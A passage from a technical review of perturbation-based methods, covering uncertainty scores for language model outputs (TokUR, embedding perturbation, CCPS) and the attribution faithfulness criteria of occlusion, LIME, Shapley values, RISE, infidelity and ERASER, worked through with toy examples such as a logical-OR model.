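4. Compute the entropy of the final answers. If seven are "3" and three are "4", the entropy is 0.61 nats.

They use the same vector in every chosen layer because independent noise in different layers might cancel out.

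Liu and colleagues justify treating these noisy models as plausible by pointing out that posteriors concentrate as training data grow, and that language models train on enormous amounts of text. This is a good reason to keep the noise small, but it doesn't justify equal noise in every coordinate, because a posterior is narrow where the data constrain the parameters and wide where they don't. A common approximation sets the posterior's covariance to the inverse of the Fisher information summed over the training examples.

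Suppose the training data supply a total Fisher information of 10,000 about one parameter and 100 about another, so their posterior variances are about 0.0001 and 0.01. Suppose also that two questions each depend on only one of these parameters, with the same sensitivity. Adding equal noise to both parameters gives the two questions the same score. Noise with the posterior variances would give the question that depends on the second parameter a score 100 times higher. Sensitivity to equal noise therefore can't distinguish a topic that the training data covered thoroughly from one that they barely covered.

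Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *TokUR*, perturb the weights directly. In every attention layer, they change the two matrices that determine which earlier positions a token draws on, replacing each matrix $W_0$ with

$$W = W_0 + U'\epsilon^\top$$

Here $U'$ contains the eight output directions in which $W_0$ acts most strongly, and the entries of $\epsilon$ are independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The original model generates the response, and two perturbed copies then produce output distributions for each token. Zhang and colleagues use these distributions to compute the total uncertainty and its aleatoric and epistemic parts. The score for the response is the sum over its tokens. With two copies, the epistemic part averages about half its true value when the noise is small, but a constant factor doesn't affect rankings.

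Zhang and colleagues draw new weights at every token, so no single alternative model evaluates the whole response. They found that this helped more than keeping one draw throughout when choosing among sampled solutions to competition mathematics problems. That is a practical reason to redraw the weights, but redrawing makes it harder to regard the noise as a collection of coherent alternative models.

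The size of the noise is also hard to reconcile with a posterior. Liu and colleagues choose $\alpha$ from six values by validation performance. Zhang and colleagues set $\sigma$ to 0.1 after checking how well different values separated right from wrong answers, and they warn that estimates become unreliable above about 0.2. Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations*, used TokUR as a baseline for finding errors within a response and got the best results with $\sigma = 0.001$. Zhang's and Wen's groups both tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The width of a model's posterior doesn't depend on what the user wants to detect, so this hundredfold difference suggests that the noise level is a tuning parameter of the detection method.

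### Noise as a set of alternative contexts

Wen and colleagues leave the model alone and perturb its input. They have two methods, and both apply to a finished response:

- **Random perturbation.** Add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to the embeddings of the question and the response, 20 times. A token's score is the variance of its log-probability over the 20 runs.
- **Adversarial perturbation.** Find the direction that lowers the probability of the whole response, and move every embedding coordinate by 0.0001 in that direction. A token's score is the fall in its log-probability.

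A token's probability depends only on earlier tokens, so each run gives scores for the entire response. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the random method added 0.90 seconds and the adversarial method 0.28 seconds to an average generation time of 12.79 seconds.

In their example, a model tracks footballers who swap positions and wrongly writes that Claire is now "left" midfielder. One perturbation lowers the probability of "left" from 0.773 to 0.696. Elsewhere the model begins a sentence with "At", which has a probability of only 0.252 because "After" and "Now" would also have worked. The same perturbation barely changes that probability. The perturbation score is higher at the mistake than at the harmless choice between openings, where entropy is high.

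For small noise, the random score is $\sigma^2$ times the squared length of the gradient of the token's log-probability. Its average over the tokens the model might have chosen is $\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}(G)$, where $G$ is the pullback Fisher metric for the embeddings. This average is twice the noise information. So the score measures how strongly a token depends on the preceding text. Wen and colleagues suggest that sensitive tokens tend to carry information from earlier reasoning.

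Correct reasoning should depend on the preceding text, however. Song, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Inv-Entropy*, work out a case in which output variance does indicate a fault. Let $f^*$ be the correct function and $\hat f$ the model, each with a single number as output. They perturb the input $x$ only in directions in which $f^*$ is flat, so the right answer stays the same. For small noise,

$$\mathrm{Var}[\hat f] \approx \sigma^2\,\|\nabla \hat f(x)\|^2 \sin^2\theta$$

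where $\theta$ is the angle between the gradients of $\hat f$ and $f^*$. Since the right answer is constant, any variance is the model's mistake.

Isotropic noise gives the same expression without the sine. If both gradients are $(2, 0)$, the model responds as it should, and the variance is zero under the restricted noise but $4\sigma^2$ under isotropic noise. If the model's gradient is instead $(2, 1)$, the two values are $\sigma^2$ and $5\sigma^2$, so most of the isotropic score comes from sensitivity the model should have. For example, the answer to a word problem about 96 deliveries should change if 96 becomes 97, and the slope in that direction adds to the isotropic score.

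Wen and colleagues address worries about unnatural inputs by regenerating text from the perturbed embeddings, and find that it stays coherent and on topic. This is good evidence that the noise doesn't break the model, but it doesn't separate proper from improper sensitivity. Paraphrases come closer because they should preserve the answer, although Song and colleagues acknowledge that sampling only inputs with exactly the same meaning is difficult.

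### Disagreement and missing knowledge

When asked to name a UK city, a model that knows all of them might give ten of them equal probability. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 on each logit then produces a noise information of about 0.11 nats. The same noise on a prediction of $(0.98, 0.01, 0.01)$ produces about 0.005 nats. The supposedly epistemic score is more than twenty times higher for the question with many good answers, even if the model has nothing left to learn about it. Noise of a fixed size can't make both scores nearly zero, as a posterior based on enough data would.

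The aleatoric and epistemic parts of TokUR's score seem to carry much the same information about errors. Zhang and colleagues measure the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong response has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 50%. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the aleatoric score reached 80.6% and the epistemic score 79.7% for Llama-3.2-1B. For Qwen2.5-7B, the aleatoric score was the better predictor, at 84.7% against 81.9%.

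Writing short biographies is a better test of missing knowledge because it depends on recalling facts. Zhang and colleagues kept the half of Qwen2.5-3B's responses with the lowest uncertainty and measured the share of correct claims. Selecting by the aleatoric score raised this share from 52% across all responses to 62%, but selecting by the epistemic score lowered it to 45%. If the argument were right, the epistemic score should have helped most here.

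Evidence also suggests that perturbation adds something to ordinary sampling. When Zhang and colleagues raised the sampling temperature, the aleatoric score rose noticeably while the epistemic score hardly changed. Liu and colleagues computed answer entropy on grade-school mathematics questions once with noise but no random sampling, and once with random sampling but no noise. The correlation between the two was only 0.58, although with ten answers per question, chance variation alone would lower it somewhat. They also found that raising the temperature from 0.8 to 1.0 improved error detection little, whereas adding noise at 0.8 did help. These results make it unlikely that the noise merely imitates a higher temperature, but what it adds may not be a measure of missing knowledge.

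### How well the scores predict errors

The claim about errors has the most evidence. In Liu and colleagues' main case study, adding noise to the upper layers of Llama-2-7B raised the AUROC on grade-school mathematics from 71.6% to 76.1%, while the accuracy of the majority answer barely changed, from 23.6% to 24.1%. Phi-3-mini gained the most, from 65.9% to 72.5%. Gains were smaller on trivia questions, where Phi-3-mini's AUROC was almost unchanged, at 82.00% without noise and 82.02% with it. Liu and colleagues suggest that multi-step reasoning gives the effects of noise more chance to accumulate, and that Phi-3's trivia score may already have been near its ceiling.

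TokUR's results look stronger, but much of the apparent advantage comes from length. Zhang and colleagues report AUROCs for Llama-3.2-1B on MATH500 with scores summed over the response and with scores averaged per token:

| Score | Summed | Per token |
|---|---|---|
| TokUR, total uncertainty | 80.6% | 57.1% |
| TokUR, epistemic part | 79.7% | 61.6% |
| Log-likelihood, no perturbation | 79.4% | 55.4% |
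| Length of the response alone | 76.3% | n/a |

Zhang and colleagues mainly compare TokUR's summed score with the per-token log-likelihood, which makes perturbation appear to add 25 percentage points. When both scores are summed, it adds about one. When both are per-token, the epistemic part still beats the log-likelihood by six points, so perturbation does provide some information beyond length. In another experiment that supports this, they used per-token scores to select among 16 sampled solutions to each problem. The epistemic score gave 28.3% accuracy and the log-likelihood gave 26.4%.

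Wen and colleagues looked for errors within each response, which avoids comparing whole responses of different lengths. For each model and subject, they collected 300 responses that contained a mistake (100 for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions) and split them into sentences. GPT-5.6 marked the first wrong sentence in each response, and a human checker agreed with 93.9% of 180 labels. They then counted how often that sentence was among the 10% or 20% with the highest uncertainty scores. Choosing sentences at random would include it about 10% or 20% of the time, or slightly more in short responses.

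| Model and test | Share flagged | Random | Adversarial | Maximum entropy | TokUR | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, mathematics | 10% | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5, mathematics | 20% | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5, logic | 20% | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3.5, GPQA | 20% | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.39 | n/a | 0.49 |

The advantage for Llama on mathematics is far larger than the margin of error of about 0.06, but it nearly disappears in the other three rows. CCP, the competing method in the second row, uses the model's ordinary probabilities but discounts function words and alternatives with the same meaning. Some of the perturbation scores' success may therefore come from skipping filler such as "At the end". This can't be the whole explanation, because CCP found only 20% of the errors in the Llama row.

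The scores do worse at detecting false claims in biographies. Wen and colleagues report AUROCs of about 0.68 for Llama and 0.60 for Qwen2.5, compared with 0.78 and 0.88 for a method that generates several biographies and checks which claims recur. That method did poorly at finding the first wrong step in a calculation because it also flags the steps that follow. An invented fact may depend only weakly on the preceding text, and perturbing that text then won't expose it.

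### Predicting errors, calibration and faithfulness

A score can be good in three ways. It predicts errors well if wrong answers tend to get higher scores than right ones. It is calibrated if its values match error rates, so that 30% of the answers with a score of 0.3 are wrong. It is faithful if it accurately reflects the model's own uncertainty. Halving calibrated scores makes them miscalibrated but doesn't change their AUROC, which depends only on how they rank the answers. Wen and colleagues claim only to rank steps within a response, and caution that their scores may not be comparable across questions.

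Three cases show how predicting errors and reporting the model's uncertainty can require different scores:

| Case | Best score for predicting errors | Faithful score |
|---|---|---|
| Stable but false answer | High | Low |
| Ambiguous question with many good answers | Low | High total uncertainty, low epistemic uncertainty |
| Fragile but correct step | Low | High |

A single case can't show whether a score is calibrated, since calibration concerns how often similar cases turn out wrong.

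A low uncertainty score under perturbation may describe the model's state accurately, but it does not warn the user when the answer is false. In *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-Based Uncertainty*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue that small disturbances make hidden states diverge when a model lacks knowledge, but concede that hallucinations occur at low uncertainty when its knowledge is systematically wrong or out of date. For example, a model that has thoroughly learned a false date may repeat it under any reasonable noise. Mathematically, a model that always returns the right number plus five has zero variance under Song and colleagues' restricted noise. In an example from Wen and colleagues, Qwen inferred from "the tractor is the second oldest" that the tractor was the second newest. The first wrong token scored higher than its neighbours, but several harmless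 tokens elsewhere scored higher still.

A model asked ten times to "Name a city in the UK" could give ten different correct answers. Liu and colleagues' method would flag these as a likely hallucination, because its final score is the entropy of all the answers and doesn't separate variation caused by the noise from variation caused by ordinary sampling. That entropy measures how varied the answers are, but it is a poor guide to whether they are wrong. Embedding perturbation may do better if the noise moves the acceptable alternatives together, as in the example of "At" and "After".

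A high uncertainty score can mark a correct step that the model would sometimes get wrong if it generated the step again. Wen and colleagues tested this on responses whose steps were all correct but whose questions produced inconsistent answers across samples. They took the 10% of sentences with the highest scores, regenerated each one ten times from the same preceding text, and counted how often the new version was wrong. They then recorded the highest error rate in each response. For Llama on mathematics, this averaged 0.31 with adversarial perturbation, 0.27 with random perturbation, and 0.23 with either entropy or TokUR. In one case, the model correctly wrote "34" but could also have written "32" or "38".

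An ordinary test of error prediction would count a high score on that "34" as a false alarm. Regeneration comes closer to testing faithfulness because it measures what the model tends to do. It still depends on correctness, since it ignores variation among right answers. Song and colleagues propose leaving correctness out and evaluating a score by how it responds to sampling temperature. This suits total uncertainty, which should rise with temperature, but it would unfairly penalise an epistemic score, because a higher temperature doesn't remove anything the model has learned.

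### Training a classifier on the response

Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability*, train a classifier to turn the response to a perturbation into a probability that the answer is correct. Their method, CCPS, works on the final hidden state for each token of an answer:

1. Find the direction in which the token's probability falls fastest.
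2. Push the hidden state along that direction in five equal steps, up to a length of 20.
3. Record features such as the original entropy, the KL divergence at each step, the gap between the top two logits, and the distance needed to change the top token.
4. Pass these features to a small neural network trained on answers labelled correct or incorrect.

The distance needed to change the top token is less novel than it sounds. Suppose there are two possible tokens, with unembedding vectors $w_1$ and $w_2$ and a logit gap of $g$, and the logits are linear in the perturbed state. The fastest route runs directly against $w_1 - w_2$, and the top token changes at a distance of

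$$\frac{g}{\|w_1 - w_2\|}$$

Perturbing the final hidden state gives an uncertainty score that, for a fixed pair of tokens, is the unperturbed logit gap in different units. With a large vocabulary, the perturbation path can also reveal other competing tokens. But no attention layers or MLPs come after this state, so perturbing it doesn't test whether the model's reasoning is stable.

CCPS is well calibrated. Khanmohammadi and colleagues measure *expected calibration error*, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. For Qwen2.5-14B on multiple-choice questions, the error was 6.3%, compared with 12.1% for Calibration-Tuning, which fine-tunes the model to judge its own answers. CCPS also had the higher AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, at 81.6% against 64.8%. When the same model wrote open-ended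 answers, CCPS still had the lower calibration error, 6.7% against 9.4%, but Calibration-Tuning had the higher AUROC, 69.3% against 66.6%.

How the classifier uses the features determines whether its output still measures the model's uncertainty. Calibration always needs outside information, because it relates scores to outcomes. If the classifier uses the training labels only to rescale a single stability score, without changing the order of the answers, its output still ranks answers by the model's stability. A network that combines many features can change that order. It might learn that a pattern of very stable responses often accompanies a popular misconception, and give those answers low confidence. This would help users, but the low confidence would reflect the training labels rather than any uncertainty in the model.

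Khanmohammadi and colleagues found that the unperturbed entropy, the gap between the top logits after perturbation, and the distance to a change of token were consistently important features. The importance of the last two suggests that stability contributes to the result. But these features overlap with ordinary confidence, as the two-token case shows. Training the same classifier on the unperturbed features alone would show how much the perturbation adds. To test faithfulness, one could compare answers that are equally stable but come from topics on which the model's accuracy differs. If the classifier gives them different confidence scores, it is using what it learned about correctness as well as the model's own uncertainty.

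## Attribution by perturbation and definitions of faithfulness

Perturbed runs can also help explain a prediction. To get an attribution from them, a researcher has to divide the change in output among the parts of the input, and the standard methods do this differently. The choice of method matters even for a tiny model. Let $f(x_1, x_2)$ be 1 if at least one input is 1, and 0 otherwise (a logical OR). We want to explain its output of 1 at (1, 1). The baseline is 0, so removing a feature sets it to 0.

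| Method | What a feature's score measures | Scores for OR |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Fall in output when only this feature is missing | (0, 0) |
| LIME | Weight of the feature in a linear model fitted to perturbed inputs | (0, 0) to (1/2, 1/2), depending on the weighting |
| Shapley values | Average change in output when features arrive in random order | (1/2, 1/2) |
| RISE | Average output when this feature stays and the rest are masked at random | (1, 1) |

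### From perturbed outputs to scores

*Occlusion* is the simplest method. In *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) credit Zeiler and Fergus with using it on image classifiers by covering parts of a picture with a grey patch. In the OR model, removing either feature alone leaves the output at 1, so both score zero. These scores are correct for single removals, but they don't show that the output depends on the two features. If the model were a logical AND, each feature would score 1, and the scores would add up to twice the output.

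*Shapley values*, from game theory, avoid both problems by averaging over every context in which a feature could appear. Let $v(S)$ be the output when only the features in the set $S$ are present. With $d$ features in a set $N$, the score of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The Shapley value of feature $i$ is the average change in the model's output when feature $i$ is added, if the features are added one at a time in random order. In the OR model, the first feature added raises the output by 1 and the second doesn't change it, so each feature gets 1/2.

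Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that Shapley values are the only additive attribution with three properties. The scores must add up to the difference between the output and the base value, absent features must score zero, and a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every context. The scores are unique only once $v$ is fixed, and there is more than one reasonable $v$. Lundberg and Lee define it as the expected output given the values of the features in $S$, but in practice they often treat the features as independent and fill in the missing ones without regard to the ones present. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two definitions generally give different Shapley values when features are correlated.

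For example, suppose a model outputs $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$, but in the data both are 1 half the time and both are 0 otherwise. At (1, 1), the independent version gives scores of (1/2, 0). The conditional version gives (1/4, 1/4), because knowing $x_2$ reveals $x_1$. The conditional scores describe what an observer can learn about the output from the features, and they give half the credit to a feature that the model never uses.

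*LIME*, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, replaces the network with a simple model that imitates it near one input:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as words or patches of similar pixels.
2. Make many versions with random parts missing, and run the classifier on each.
3. Weight each version by its closeness to the original, using $e^{-D^2/\sigma^2}$ for a version at distance $D$.
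4. Choose a small number of parts and fit a linear model to the classifier's outputs by weighted least squares. Its coefficients are the scores.

In the OR model, giving all four inputs equal weight produces a score of 1/2 for each feature. The scores fall to zero as the weight on (0, 0), the input furthest from the original, approaches zero. The kernel width $\sigma$ therefore affects the scores themselves as well as the precision of the fit.

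Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. The explanation of one prediction highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re". The word "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The explanation is useful because it suggests that the classifier relied on words unrelated to either topic. They also describe two cases that LIME can't explain. If a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no set of image patches accounts for the decision, and if the classifier is strongly non-linear even close to the input, no linear model will fit. They suggest measuring how well the linear model fits on the perturbed versions and reporting this with the explanation.

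Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, score a pixel by the average output over random masks that keep it:

$$S(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x \odot M) \mid M(\lambda) = 1\big]$$

Here $M$ is the mask, $\odot$ multiplies it with the image pixel by pixel, and $\lambda$ is the pixel's position. Masking pixels independently could confuse the classifier and would require far too many samples, so they draw a coarse grid of zeros and ones, enlarge it smoothly to the size of the image and shift it at random. A classifier had also given the label "cow" to a photograph of sheep, and the map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep.

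A RISE score is the model's average output when a feature is kept, so a feature the model ignores can still have a nonzero score. If we add a third feature that the OR model ignores and keep each feature with probability 1/2, the ignored feature scores 3/4 and the other two score 1. Only the differences between scores are informative. Subtracting the average output when a feature is hidden from the average when it is kept gives 1/2 for each of the two features the model uses and 0 for the ignored one.

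### Bounded noise in language models

Deleting a word can leave a sentence unlike anything in a language model's training data. *Noiser* (Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues, 2025) adds noise to word embeddings instead. It draws a Gaussian noise vector $n$ and, for each token, searches for the largest $k$ such that adding $kn$ to the token's embedding doesn't change the model's top prediction. It then adds $k_{\min} n$, where $k_{\min}$ is the smallest of these values, to each token's embedding in turn and records how far the probability of the original prediction falls. It repeats this with ten noise vectors.

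Using the same noise for every token makes the scores comparable, and choosing the smallest multiple ensures that no single perturbed token changes the prediction. This doesn't guarantee that the perturbed embeddings resemble those in the training data, since the prediction can stay the same even when the input is very unusual.

The scores also differ from gradients. For small Gaussian noise, first-order effects cancel on average, as they do for entropy, so the expected score depends on the curvature. A token with a steep but linear effect would score about zero on average, although with only ten draws some random first-order effect will remain.

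### Infidelity

These methods disagree even about OR, so it would help to have a way to grade them. Yeh and colleagues treat an attribution as a forecast. If $I$ is a perturbation that changes the input from $x$ to $x - I$, the attribution $\phi$ predicts that the output will fall by $\phi^\top I$. *Infidelity* is the expected squared gap between this prediction and the actual fall:

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(\phi^\top I - [f(x) - f(x - I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

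Lower infidelity is better. Suppose we remove feature 1, feature 2 or both from the OR model, each with probability 1/3. The output falls by 0, 0 and 1. Occlusion's scores, (0, 0), predict a fall of 0 each time, so the squared gaps are 0, 0 and 1, and the infidelity, which is their mean, is 1/3. The Shapley scores predict falls of 1/2, 1/2 and 1, so the squared gaps are 1/4, 1/4 and 0, and the infidelity is 1/6. The lowest possible infidelity is 1/9, at (1/3, 1/3), where every prediction is off by 1/3. No scores can bring it to zero, because a linear prediction can't match the OR model in all three cases.

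With the same model and the same input, other mixtures of removals give other winners:

| Features removed | (0, 0) | (1/3, 1/3) | (1/2, 1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time, equally often | **0** | 1/9 | 1/4 |
| One or both, all three equally often | 1/3 | **1/9** | 1/6 |
| Always both | 1 | 1/9 | **0** |

More generally, if we remove both features $w$ times as often as each one alone, the best score for each feature is $w/(1+2w)$. This is 0 when $w = 0$ and 1/3 when $w = 1$, and it approaches 1/2 as $w$ grows.

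Minimising infidelity is a least-squares regression of the output changes on the perturbations. If the matrix $\mathbb{E}[II^\top]$ has an inverse, the solution is

$$\phi^* = \mathbb{E}[II^\top]^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[I\,(f(x) - f(x-I))\big]$$

Yeh and colleagues showed that several existing methods are solutions for particular perturbations. Removing single features gives occlusion, and taking vanishingly small steps along each coordinate gives the gradient. Shapley values come from removing random subsets, with a weight on each subset of size $k$ proportional to

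$$\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{k}\,k\,(d-k)}$$

The weight is infinite when $k = d$, which forces the scores to add up to the full change. (For occlusion and Shapley values, one also has to multiply each component of $\phi^*$ by the input value.)

A faithfulness score therefore depends on the perturbations chosen. For example, whether (0, 0) or (1/2, 1/2) is the more faithful attribution for OR depends on which removals it should predict. A report that a method has low infidelity is incomplete unless it also gives the distribution of $I$.

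Yeh and colleagues made images with a bird or frog in one half and a caption in the other, and trained one model that relied on the picture and one that relied on the caption. Sixteen people used attributions to guess which half a model was using. They were right 88% of the time with the attribution that minimised infidelity, and between 47% and 53% of the time with three gradient-based attributions. The perturbations used to compute infidelity removed the left or right half of the image, the same distinction the participants had to make. The experiment supports infidelity as a measure when the perturbations test the distinction of interest, but it doesn't show that one distribution of perturbations suits every question.

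### Removing and keeping the highest-scoring features

Other criteria use the scores only to select or rank the important features. Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two for images. For the *deletion curve*, they remove pixels from most to least important and plot the probability of the predicted class. A good ranking makes this probability fall quickly, so a small area under the curve is better. For the *insertion curve*, they start from an empty or blurred image and restore pixels in the same order, so a large area is better.

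They fill deleted pixels with a constant value but start insertion from a blurred image. Inserting pixels onto a plain background creates sharp edges, so the classifier might mistake an oval patch for a balloon. Starting from a blurred image avoids these edges. Blurring works badly for deletion because a good classifier can often infer the content of a small blurred region from its surroundings.

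*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) gives a reason to prefer deletion to insertion: deletion's first steps stay close to the original image, whereas insertion starts from an arbitrary one (a black square in that paper). Insertion also favours maps that spread importance widely, because they restore more secondary information early. The paper uses this to explain why RISE does so well on insertion, while its own method, which can produce sharper maps, leads on deletion. A method's ranking on either benchmark therefore depends partly on how spread out its maps are.

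In language, the usual criteria apply to a *rationale*, a set $R$ of tokens that supposedly explains the prediction. DeYoung and colleagues introduced them in 2020 for their ERASER benchmark. If $x^{\setminus R}$ is the text without the rationale and $x^{R}$ is the rationale alone, then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x^{\setminus R}), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(x^{R})$$

where $f$ is the probability of the originally predicted class. High comprehensiveness means that the prediction suffers without the rationale. Low sufficiency, despite the name, is the good result, because it means that the rationale alone supports the prediction.

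With OR, the rationale $\{x_1\}$ has a perfect sufficiency of 0 but also a comprehensiveness of 0, the worst possible for this model. With AND, the same rationale has the best possible comprehensiveness, 1, and the worst sufficiency, also 1. A rationale therefore scores poorly on comprehensiveness when other inputs provide backup evidence, and poorly on sufficiency when its evidence works only in combination with other inputs.

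Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, construct a case in which infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness each choose a different winner. Their model has four features and an output of 20, and adding a feature never lowers the output. Removing the features one at a time lowers it by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compare three attributions and use the two highest-scoring features of each as its rationale:

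| Attribution | Rationale | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

The first attribution exactly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, yet its top two features produce an output of only 1 on their own. Better measurement can't resolve this disagreement, because it doesn't come from measurement error. Shanklin and colleagues argue that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement. A faithful explanation must be accurate, but a list of features with scores has no definite claim to check. The list could mean that the output depends on these features, that they are enough to produce it, or that the scores predict the effect of changing them.

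They suggest choosing which claim to test according to how the explanation will be used. Their example is the notice that American lenders must send to people they turn down, giving the principal reasons. Suppose a short credit history and high credit utilisation together add 4 to an applicant's risk score but add nothing separately, while a past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values divide the joint effect into 2 and 2, so a notice with two reasons would list the delinquency and the inquiries. But correcting the utilisation figure alone would lower the score by 4. If that figure was a clerical error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. Occlusion would handle this case better, but it would fail if the lender added a penalty when *either* of two factors was bad, as in the OR model. If both were bad, correcting one alone would not change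 the score, so occlusion would attribute nothing to either factor.

The choice of criterion also affects the evidence for Noiser. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues used soft versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which randomly mask parts of each token's embedding in proportion to its score, and compared the results with those of random attributions on a log scale. Noiser came first on all three tasks and in all six language models they tested. On short factual prompts such as "LeBron James professionally plays the sport of", it averaged 1.81, compared with 0.59 for the next best method and 0.46 for occlusion. Some of this large lead may arise because the test partly corrupts embeddings, much as Noiser does, whereas occlusion removes whole tokens.

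Ghasemi Madani and colleagues also compared ways of setting the noise level. The multiple $k_{\min}$ was best on average, but in both Gemma models, noise scaled by its expected Euclidean length did better. In another test, they gave a second language model the highest-scoring half of the words and asked it to complete the prompt. It succeeded 51% of the time with words chosen by occlusion and 45% with words chosen by Noiser. They classify this as a test of plausibility, which is right, because the second model's success doesn't show which words the first model used.

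### Agreement and validity

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, build the choice of perturbations into the definition. For them, an attribution is faithful with respect to a model, a family of interventions and a tolerance $\xi$ if it meets two conditions:

- **Agreement.** The scores predict the observed effect of the interventions in the family to within $\xi$.
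- **Validity.** The training of the model covered the perturbed states that these interventions create, or explicitly regularised the model for them.

Infidelity averages over perturbations, so it can be low even when a few predictions are far off. If agreement requires every prediction to be within the tolerance, it limits the worst error. For the OR model with all three removals in the family, the worst error is 1 for (0, 0), 1/2 for (1/2, 1/2) and 1/3 for (1/3, 1/3). With a tolerance of 1/3, (1/3, 1/3) is the only attribution that passes, and with a smaller tolerance none does. If the family contains only single removals, (0, 0) passes even with a tolerance of zero.

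Validity is the more unusual condition, because it depends on how the model was trained and can't be checked from the scores. According to Madsen and colleagues, most standard baselines fail it, so the measured effect may reflect how the network extrapolates to unfamiliar inputs. Their language model, Steerling-8B, learned to reconstruct text in which a mask token replaced random words. They score each input token by masking it, the same kind of perturbation used throughout the model's training, and measuring how far the logit of an output token falls.

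However, agreement can be trivial. Scores computed by masking one token at a time perfectly predict the effects of those same maskings, since they are the same measurements. The condition is harder to meet when the family includes interventions not used to compute the scores, such as masking two tokens together.

### Must a faithful attribution be stable?

Many researchers also want an explanation to stay about the same when the input barely changes. Yeh and colleagues measure this with *maximum sensitivity*, the largest change in the attribution within a distance $r$ of the input:

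$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max}(\phi, x, r) = \max_{\|y - x\| \le r} \|\phi(y) - \phi(x)\|$$

Stability can't be sufficient for faithfulness, because an attribution that gives the same scores for every input has a maximum sensitivity of zero and explains nothing. We also shouldn't expect a stable explanation of an unstable model. But Yeh and colleagues do link sensitivity to infidelity by showing that if an attribution varies much more than the model does around some input, its infidelity must be high somewhere nearby.

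They also found that moderate smoothing can improve both sensitivity and infidelity. Averaging the gradient over noisy copies of handwritten digits cut its maximum sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and its infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. On small colour photographs, infidelity fell from 15.99 to 13.94 and sensitivity stayed at 1.15. Infidelity can fall because, for Gaussian perturbations, the formula for $\phi^*$ reduces to the gradient averaged over those same perturbations. Smoothing therefore turns the gradient, which describes the effect of tiny steps, into the attribution with the lowest possible infidelity for steps as large as the noise.

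Stability isn't always desirable in an attribution. For a model that outputs the larger of two numbers, the gradient is (1, 0) at (1, 0.99) and (0, 1) at (0.99, 1). The attribution reverses even though the inputs are almost identical and the output is 1 both times. This reversal is correct for tiny perturbations, since only the larger number affects the output. Shapley values with a baseline of zero barely change, from (0.505, 0.495) to (0.495, 0.505), and they are also correct, as averages over complete removals. Whether a faithful attribution is stable here depends on which perturbations it describes.

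Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, object to the usual stability tests for another reason. Those tests count two inputs as similar if they are numerically or visually close, even if the network treats them very differently. In one of their examples, the network misclassified about half of the copies of an image after uniform noise between −0.05 and 0.05 was added, and 85% when the limit was raised to 0.06. If an attribution changes along with the network's output, a low stability score reflects a weakness of the network rather than of the attribution method.

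Their alternative, *output similarity-based robustness*, compares only inputs that are close to the original and whose logit for the predicted class is within $\delta$ of the original logit. The score is the average distance between the attributions. They produce such inputs with a generative network trained separately for each image.

This removes one source of unfairness, but a network can produce similar outputs for different reasons. The two inputs to the maximum function have identical outputs, so the new measure would count the gradient's reversal as a fault. A network could likewise recognise a dog by its ears in one photograph and by its tail in another, and give both the same logit. Matching a single logit doesn't guarantee the same output distribution, since the other logits can change. Kiourti and colleagues also choose a large $\delta$ in their experiments to include a wide range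 of images, which weakens the condition that distinguishes their measure. An attribution that never changes still gets a perfect score, so the measure must be used alongside a test of faithfulness.

### Evidence, contradiction and fragility

Instability can also occur within a single comparison. Suppose we take a photograph and a copy with a different background, and gradually sharpen both from the same blur. The difference between the model's two outputs may grow steadily, change sign, or become large and then vanish. Averaging the absolute difference would not distinguish these three cases. *DECAF* (Lei You, 2026) proposes a way to separate them.

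Let $r(t)$ be the difference between the two outputs at stage $t$ and $d = r(1)$ the difference when both images are fully visible. After choosing a threshold $\epsilon$, the researcher sorts the responses as follows:

- If $|d| \ge \epsilon$, responses with the same sign as $d$ are *evidence* and responses with the opposite sign are *contradiction*.
- If $|d| < \epsilon$, all responses are *fragility*.

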